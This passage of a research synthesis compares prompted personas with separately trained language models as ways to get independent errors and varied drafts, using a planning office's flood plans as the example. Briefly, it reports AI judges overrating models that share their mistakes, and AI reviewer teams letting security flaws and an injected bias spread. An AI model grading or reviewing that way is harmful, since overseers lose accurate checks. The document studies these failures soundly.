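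Neither prompted personas nor separately trained models help if the fault is in the brief. If the brief tells every proposer to use the old rainfall table, they are all likely to make the same mistake. Knight and Leveson describe an earlier experiment that used specifications in three different languages. One person had written all three, so Knight and Leveson considered the independence "syntactic only". An office has the same problem if one planner rewords a single brief into five persona prompts.

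### The experiment repeated with coding agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the original specification to AI agents. They tested 69 combinations of five coding tools (including Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and Cursor), 23 models and three programming languages. Of these, 48 produced a program that passed 200 tests, and 27 of those programs made no mistakes on a million inputs. Two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

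That ratio of about four is lower than the 1986 ratio of ten, but it doesn't show that the agents were more independent than the students. One very bad program failed 10,469 times, and chance overlaps with it account for about 85 of the 115 expected cases.

The counts of matching pairs imply that 16 of the 21 faulty programs failed on exactly the same 419 inputs. Eight of the 16 were in Rust, four in Python and four in Pascal. The most common mistake was in finding the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs computed the circle through all three, which is too big when the points form a long, flat triangle. The mistake is easy to make because the formula they used is standard for a slightly different problem.

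Changing the tool made only a modest difference. Among pairs of faulty programs, 65% of those from the same tool failed on identical inputs, compared with 55% of those from different tools. The tool only roughly indicates which company developed the model, since one of the five tools ran both Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma models.

The researchers also formed every possible group of three from the 48 programs. On average, a single program failed 387 times and a majority vote of three failed 131 times, which they present as strong evidence that the method is useful. But without the one very bad program, the average for single programs would be about 173, so most of the gain came from outvoting that program. A quarter of the groups contained at least two of the 16 programs with identical failures, and voting couldn't correct any of the 419 errors in those groups. Voting among three versions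 protects well against one unusually bad proposer, but much less against a common misconception. Ron and colleagues note that their results come from one specification and one attempt per combination.

### How often models choose the same wrong answer

When two proposers get the same figure wrong in different ways, the council can detect the disagreement. Matching errors are more dangerous because the proposers agree on the wrong figure.

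In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Elliot Kim and his co-authors measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They used the results of multiple-choice tests on two public leaderboards:

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, when both were wrong | Expected from random guesses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
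| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Random guessing is a weak baseline because test writers deliberately include tempting wrong options, and two people would probably also agree on wrong answers more often than chance. The researchers also had 20 models rate how well 60 CVs matched 30 job descriptions, and rated a quarter of the pairs themselves for comparison. Models tended to deviate from the human ratings in the same direction, and the deviations of two typical models from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65.

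None of these results shows how often both models are wrong, which is what the formulas describe. The office needs to know both that rate and how often the wrong answers match. If two drafts are both wrong on 3.8% of the figures and give the same wrong answer on 60% of those, the council would see matching errors on 2.3% of the figures. On the other 1.5%, the drafts would disagree and someone could notice.

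The researchers then looked for factors that make two models' wrong answers match. On Hugging Face, two models of average accuracy with different developers and architectures gave the same answer on about 40% of the questions that both missed. Sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points to this rate, and sharing an architecture added 7.6.

On Helm, having the same developer raised the rate at which two models gave matching wrong answers by only 2.2 points. The rate rose by about 13.5 points if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. An office that picks the best model from each of two developers may therefore be picking a pair whose remaining mistakes are unusually alike. Part of this could come from errors in the answer keys, since two good models that both correctly answer a question whose key is wrong would count as sharing a mistake.

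According to the same paper, Goel and colleagues (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Their measure of similarity adjusts for accuracy, treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and uses the probability each model gives to every option. Measures that adjust for chance agreement usually have the form

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

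For example, two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would agree about 65% of the time if their errors were independent and their wrong answers random (0.8² plus a third of 0.2²). If they actually agree 80% of the time, the score is 0.147/0.347, or about 0.42. Without the adjustment, any two accurate models would look similar because both are usually right.

Different company names don't guarantee different models. Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public statement that the two were related. Before relying on two vendors for independent figures, an office could ask both a few hundred questions with known answers and compare their mistakes.

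Shared errors also make AI critics less reliable. The researchers had the most accurate model from each developer grade the others in place of the answer key. Each judge overrated models that were less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same one. This effect could be especially large for models from the judge's own developer.

In a simulation of hiring, each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms' rankings had been independent, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. Similarly, if the office used many models as filters, they could all reject an unusual flood plan.

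### Personas that misread the same stories

Fewer papers report error correlations between personas. In *Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction*, Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues (2026) asked 31 personas which of two stories was more like a third. Eighteen personas were practitioners with a method of analysis, such as a computational narratologist or a postcolonial critic. The other 13 were lay people, including a taxi driver, a nurse and a pirate. Each persona ran on three open models and answered 200 questions with known answers.

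| | Practitioners | Lay people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average accuracy of one persona | 71.0% | 71.7% |
| Correlation between two personas' errors | 0.388 | 0.461 |
| Both personas wrong | 16.4% | 17.3% |
| Both wrong, if errors were independent | 8.4% | 8.0% |
| Accuracy of a majority vote, all three models | 76.0% | 75.3% |

The practitioners were individually slightly worse, but their errors overlapped less and their majority vote was slightly better. The theory predicts this, but the evidence is weak. A gap of 0.7 points on 200 questions amounts to between one and two questions, and when the personas ran only on Gemma, the lay people's vote was ahead, at 74.5% to 74.1%.

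It is much clearer that two personas in either group were both wrong about twice as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. On Gemma, all 31 personas were wrong on nearly 3% of the questions, or about six of the 200. If each had been wrong 28% of the time, independently of the others, this would essentially never have happened.

The personas also changed the failure rate. On Gemma, the feminist literary critic was right 66.2% of the time and the high school student 74.5%. The researchers point out that some of the critic's "errors" may be valid readings missing from the answer key. A planning office would have the same difficulty with questions of value, because it can check whether a tenants' organiser persona has the design storm right, but no answer key can settle whether moving forty households is fair.

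Upravitelev and colleagues also searched for the eight personas whose combined vote was most accurate. The chosen eight scored 82.0% on the 200 questions used to choose them and 70.5% on 400 new ones, hardly better than the 70.25% for all 31 personas. An office that chose a panel of personas by their record on a few past flood schemes would probably also find that the panel did hardly better than the full set on new schemes.

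### Why variety scores can't replace these measurements

In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, there were 32 pairs of programs, each with one in Rust and one in Pascal, in which both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Almost any measure of the text would count the two programs in each pair as different.

Nearly identical proposals can also differ in their mistakes. In the 1986 experiment, one programmer wrote y[i] where the program needed y[j], which caused 1,297 failures in a million tests. A corrected copy would differ by one letter, so the two would count as duplicates under a variety score, but the corrected copy would avoid all of those failures.

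Variety scores use only the text, so they miss these differences, just as they missed the outdated rainfall table. Disagreement about facts is more useful because it gives a minimum number of errors without needing an answer key. If two proposers give different values for 12% of the figures, at least one of them is wrong each time, so their error rates must add up to at least 12%. But disagreement doesn't show how often they agree on a wrong value. Knight and Leveson raised the same objection to testing a program by writing it twice and accepting any output on which the two versions agreed.

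To measure joint failures directly, the office has to check its proposers on a long list of past figures. At the rates in the example, two drafts from one proposer would both be wrong on about 38 of 1,000 figures, and two models that share half of their hard figures would both be wrong on about 23. With only 50 figures, the counts would be about two and one, a difference too small to detect.

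## Personas and separate models compared in the same experiments

Comparing persona studies with studies of separate models is unreliable because they usually differ in their tasks, team sizes and measures of variety. A few researchers have varied both personas and models in one experiment. Yang and colleagues, who proposed the effective channel count K*, ran the most complete comparison, but they used questions with right answers instead of asking for plans.

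### Four kinds of team

The experiments used teams built from three open models, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which are small and old by current standards. The teams had 2, 4, 8, 12 or 16 agents and answered questions from seven benchmarks. These included GSM8K, TruthfulQA, a medical exam, a formal logic test and ARC, which has multiple-choice school science questions and is unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles. In voting teams, the agents answered separately and the majority decided. In debating teams, the agents could respond to one another over four rounds.

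In the plain condition, every agent used the same model and default prompt. The other conditions gave each agent its own persona (for example, an expert mathematician or a careful logician), mixed the three models, or did both. The single-model figures are averages over three runs, one per model.

| Team | Best accuracy, voting | Best accuracy, debate | Voting agents needed to match 16 plain ones |
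| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One model, no personas | 65.5% | 65.5% | 16 |
| One model, personas | 66.0% | 66.1% | 8 |
| Three models, no personas | 71.5% | 71.3% | 4 |
| Three models, personas | 76.9% | 77.4% | 2 |

In voting, personas added half a point to a team built on one model and more than five points to a team of mixed models. The exact scores are uncertain because another table in the paper, which appears to cover the same two mixed-model conditions, gives different averages across its seven benchmarks (73.7% and 78.5%). The gap is about five points in both tables.

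### More variety with the same accuracy

On ARC, Yang and colleagues reported K* beside accuracy. These are the results for voting:

| Team | K* | Accuracy | K* among right answers | K* among wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One model, no personas | 1.201 | 81.3% | 1.183 | 1.173 |
| One model, personas | 1.349 | 81.5% | 1.318 | 1.222 |
| Three models, no personas | 1.245 | 83.8% | 1.223 | 1.161 |
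| Three models, personas | 1.521 | 87.5% | 1.484 | 1.297 |

Personas alone raised the variety score, K*, by 0.149 and accuracy by 0.2 points. Separate models alone raised K* by only 0.044 but accuracy by 2.5 points. Choosing between these two teams by K* would therefore have selected the less accurate one.

This is probably because K* measures how differently the agents write, while voting works better when they make different mistakes. A mathematician persona and a logician persona explain their answers in different terms, but if the underlying model has a fact about magnets wrong, both personas will probably get it wrong. Two models from different developers may write similar explanations but differ in which facts they get right.

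The theory of Yang and colleagues allows for this, because its bound on the remaining uncertainty, (1 − α)^K, depends on how useful each channel is (α) as well as on K. If α is 0.5 for the plain team and K* stands in for K, the bound is 0.5^1.201, or 0.435. Personas raise K* to 1.349, but a small drop in α, to 0.46, would cancel the gain from the extra variety and leave the bound at 0.435.

They also found that K* among the right answers predicts accuracy much better than K* overall. Across all the tests, team size and condition explained 6% of the differences in accuracy. Adding overall K* raised this to 21%, and adding K* among the right answers instead raised it to 39%. Part of that link is probably automatic, since a more accurate team has more right answers, and K* can be higher for a larger set. On ARC, even this improved measure ranked the persona team above the team of separate models.

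A 2.5-point gain on ARC is only about three questions, since scores for individual teams come in steps of about 0.8 points, which implies roughly 126 questions. The debating teams showed the same pattern, with personas lowering accuracy by 0.7 points and separate models raising it by 1.7, but this is weak confirmation because the benchmark was the same.

### Why personas can add more to a mixed team

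With both changes together, accuracy on ARC rose by 6.1 points, more than twice the sum of the separate gains. A voting threshold could produce this. Suppose model A always answers a question correctly, models B and C usually give the same wrong answer and are right only one time in five, and personas lead one more agent in five on B and C to the right answer. A team of 15 needs eight correct votes. Split evenly across the three models, it would get seven without personas and nine with them.

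| Team of 15 | Right votes without personas | Right votes with personas |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All model A | 15 | 15 |
| All model B | 3 | 6 |
| All model C | 3 | 6 |
| Five agents from each | 7 | 9 |

The personas change some votes in the B and C teams but don't change either team's result. In the mixed team, they change the result because the vote is already close. Yang and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it fits their finding that personas helped mixed teams much more than single-model teams. Separate models can also help without personas. If B and C had favoured different wrong answers, the mixed team's seven right votes would have beaten two groups of four wrong votes.

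Personas alone sometimes help more. On the formal logic test, with 16 voting agents, they raised the average score for single models from 43.1% to 48.7%. Mixing models without personas gave 50.0%, and combining the two gave 54.0%. Personas added 11.9 points on Llama and 5.6 on Qwen, but Mistral lost 0.8. Logic questions can be solved in several ways, so a persona may lead the model to a method that works. On the medical exam, which depends more on knowledge, adding personas to a mixed voting team gained between 0.4 and 2.5 points. A design storm also depends on knowledge, so personas probably can't correct errors in it.

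Mixed models also look better in this comparison because the baseline is the average single model, and Mistral was much weaker than the other two in the logic votes. Yang and colleagues report that the mixed team beat the best single model by up to 14.3 points on the logic test, but those figures match their debate results. In voting, the mixed team with personas scored between 1.6 points below and 4.0 points above the best single model with personas. A planning office that already knows its best model would gain less from mixing models than the headline figures suggest.

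In two other tests, the gain over the best model was also small or negative. When Upravitelev and colleagues had practitioner personas judge stories, the personas' vote was 74.2% accurate on the best single model and 76.0% across all three models, a difference of three or four questions in 200. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but on average, 87% of the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option.

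Yang and colleagues also tested two closed OpenAI models on the logic test. GPT-5 mini scored between 0% and 6% without varied prompts and between 35% and 55% with them. The test offers four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The low scores were therefore probably caused by a formatting problem that the new prompts fixed, which makes this result weak evidence about the effect of variety. GPT-4.1 mini gained a more ordinary 4 to 6 points.

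### How original one answer is, and how varied a set is

The tests so far have right answers, and flood plans don't. The work on creative tasks is closer, though it can be misread. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models for uses for a plastic bottle. They used ten prompts and collected 100 responses from each model to each prompt. An automatic scorer rated the originality of every idea from 1 to 5. They then split each response's average score into parts:

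score = overall average + model effect + prompt effect + effect of that pairing + sampling variation

| Source of the differences | Originality | Number of ideas |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choice of model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Choice of prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Particular pairing of model and prompt | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Repeated sampling | 10.6% | 33.7% |

The table covers originality, which is scored one response at a time, so it doesn't show that changing the prompt gives nearly as much variety across a set of responses as changing the model. If five personas proposed five different flood schemes that each scored 3.9, the prompt would explain none of the variation in originality, although the council would have five real options. If one prompt always produced the same floodwall scoring 2 and another always produced the same floating garden scoring 4.4, the prompt would explain all of the variation,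 but the council would have only two options.

The percentages also depend on which prompts the researchers chose. Four of the ten only reworded, reordered, reformatted or misspelled the plain prompt, and these had little effect on originality. Only one was a persona, which told the model that it was the most creative person on the planet. It raised average originality from 3.49 to 3.89, about as much as a prompt without a persona that urged the model to think across different fields. With the persona, originality rose from 3.52 to 4.39 on Grok 4.1 but only from 3.39 to 3.51 on Llama 3.3 70B. The persona also cut the average number of ideas per response from 58 to 20.

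Haase and colleagues counted repeated ideas, which comes closer to measuring variety. Gemma 3 27B repeated itself in 64% of its output, while 99.5% of GPT-5.1's ideas were unique. These counts compare exact wording, so two descriptions of the same bottle planter count as different ideas. They also measure repetition within each model, not overlap between models.

*Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) measures the variety of sets directly. It compares work made with Qwen3-235B without a persona, the same model with personas, and five models, all with personas. In the modes reported, personas increased variety, and adding four more models increased it further. The researchers also collected the work under different policies with and without personas, so some of the gain from personas may come from that difference. The experiment didn't test several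 models without personas, so it can't show what separate models add alone.

### Teams whose members influence each other

Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026) reached a much less favourable conclusion about both methods in *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*. Over five rounds, their agents gave a numerical score with reasons, saw the other agents' feedback and scored again. The researchers tested 23 teams in which every agent used the same model with a different persona, and 16 that mixed models.

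| Task | Team | Problem | Where the mixed teams used different models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writing code | One programmer and four reviewers | Certain security flaws became more common in approved code | One model for the programmer and another for all the reviewers |
| Scoring résumés | Four evaluators | One agent's ethnic and gender bias spread to the others | A different model for each evaluator |
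| Reviewing research papers | Three reviewers, an author and a meta-reviewer | Gaps in average score between research fields grew | One model for each role, so the reviewers shared a model |

In most settings, the variance of the agents' scores fell by at least half. In the coding task, the team process cut the overall rate of security flaws by up to half. But some kinds of flaw, such as redirecting users to an unchecked web address, became more common among the programs that reviewers considered ready to use. Several of these kinds of flaw were the same across models. The mixed teams had the same problems as the persona teams on all three tasks.

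This seems to contradict Yang and colleagues' finding that mixed models helped. One possible explanation is that their voters worked independently, while the agents of Ganesh and colleagues influenced each other. Interaction can destroy independence. Suppose two proposers each get 10% of the figures in a flood plan wrong, independently. They are both wrong on 1% of the figures and disagree on 18% (counting only cases where one is right). If they then discuss every disagreement and settle on one of the two figures at random, both are still wrong on 10%, but the council can no longer find errors by comparing the plans. If the discussion settles on the right figure 80% of the time, both are wrong on only 4.6%, but comparing the plans would reveal none of those errors.

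Interaction can't be the whole explanation, because mixed teams did as well in debate as in voting in Yang and colleagues' tests. The two studies also measured different things. Yang and colleagues measured average accuracy, which can rise while a few shared errors remain. Ganesh and colleagues looked for particular errors that survived or grew, and found them even where the overall rate of security flaws had fallen. A planning office could get better cost estimates on average and still find the same outdated rainfall table in every plan.

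The mixed teams were also a limited test of independence. In the coding and paper-reviewing tasks, the agents who judged the work still shared one model. Only the hiring task gave every evaluator a different model, and there the researchers introduced the bias themselves by adding instructions to one evaluator's prompt for two rounds. The other evaluators picked up the bias and kept some of it after the researchers removed the instructions. This shows that a mixed panel can be influenced, but not that its models had the same bias from training, which is the main question about separately trained proposers. The coding task gives better evidence of shared bias from training, since models from several developers left the same security flaws in place.

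A team's structure can also reduce variety. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) studies agents that write research proposals together, a task closer to planning than most of the others here. When the agents were personas on one model, the variety of their proposals collapsed if some had more authority than others. A lead engineer persona that comments on everyone else's flood plans might have the same effect. The office can avoid much of the risk by collecting all drafts and criticisms before any agent sees another's work.

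### Null results for personas

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, found that personas made agents behave differently but did not make their groups more successful. In his game, ten GPT-4.1 agents each named a whole number, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't communicate and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. He ran 200 groups with no personas, 200 with personas, and 200 with personas and an instruction to think about what the others might do.

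Agents with personas had more stable individual habits, but success rates didn't differ significantly among the three conditions. Persona diversity also had no significant effect on performance in a further analysis (p = 0.403). However, Riedl found higher success with personas on some other models, including Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B.

The game rewards agents for taking complementary parts. If all ten lower their numbers after hearing "too high", the total falls too far. A cattle rancher and an accountant may guess differently and still both lower their numbers. The result doesn't contradict the evidence that personas make first ideas more varied, because a council can use two different flood plans even if the people who wrote them didn't coordinate. The main experiment also doesn't compare personas with separate models, since all ten agents used the same model.

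*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) gave 14 models the same 50 personas and had them play games in which players do better by giving different answers. Across all pairs of models, personas didn't help the players diverge. Personas hurt performance in the version where players had to match, so they clearly changed the answers. Even with personas, the models were significantly worse than people at diverging.

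### What each option costs

Personas need no extra supplier and little staff time, but they can make each draft worse. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) reports that an expert persona lowered a model's accuracy on MMLU from 71.6% to 68.0%. On a question about two dice, the model correctly counted one way to roll a total below 3, but with a mathematics persona it counted nine.

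*How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models with and without personas on the same tasks. Personas gave answers more expert depth, but they lowered accuracy at following strict instructions by 17 to 30 points in every model. They also led the models to add more unsupported real-world detail. The drop in accuracy matters to an office whose brief sets a budget limit or forbids building on a nature reserve. If 80% of plain drafts met the brief, five usable plans would take about six drafts. With a drop of 17 to 30 points, they would take eight to ten, and someone would have to check the invented details. An office could limit these problems by using personas only to choose the schemes, then having the model write up each one and estimate its cost with a plain prompt.

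Separate models avoid that penalty, but the office needs an account with each developer, has to send its brief to several companies, and must check whether each model is good enough. It also can't rely on every model staying available. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* had to leave two models out of its persona analysis because the developers had withdrawn them. A city could not train several models of its own, and Ganesh and colleagues call doing so computationally infeasible for state-of-the-art models.

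Mixing models and personas takes fewer calls when the aim is accuracy by voting. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, two agents with different models and personas matched 16 plain agents with an eighth of the calls. If the office only wants drafts, mixing doesn't reduce the number of calls, because five flood plans take five calls whether they come from one model or five. If it only wants variety, it can stay with one model and use Gacha Decoding, which gave more variety than personas but took up to seven calls per answer.

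An office with access to three models can also combine the two methods without extra calls by giving the engineer and ecologist prompts to one model, the housing officer and emergency planner prompts to another, and the drainage manager prompt to the third. Checking the models' past figures takes more work, because the office needs to measure the mistakes shared by each of the three pairs of models.
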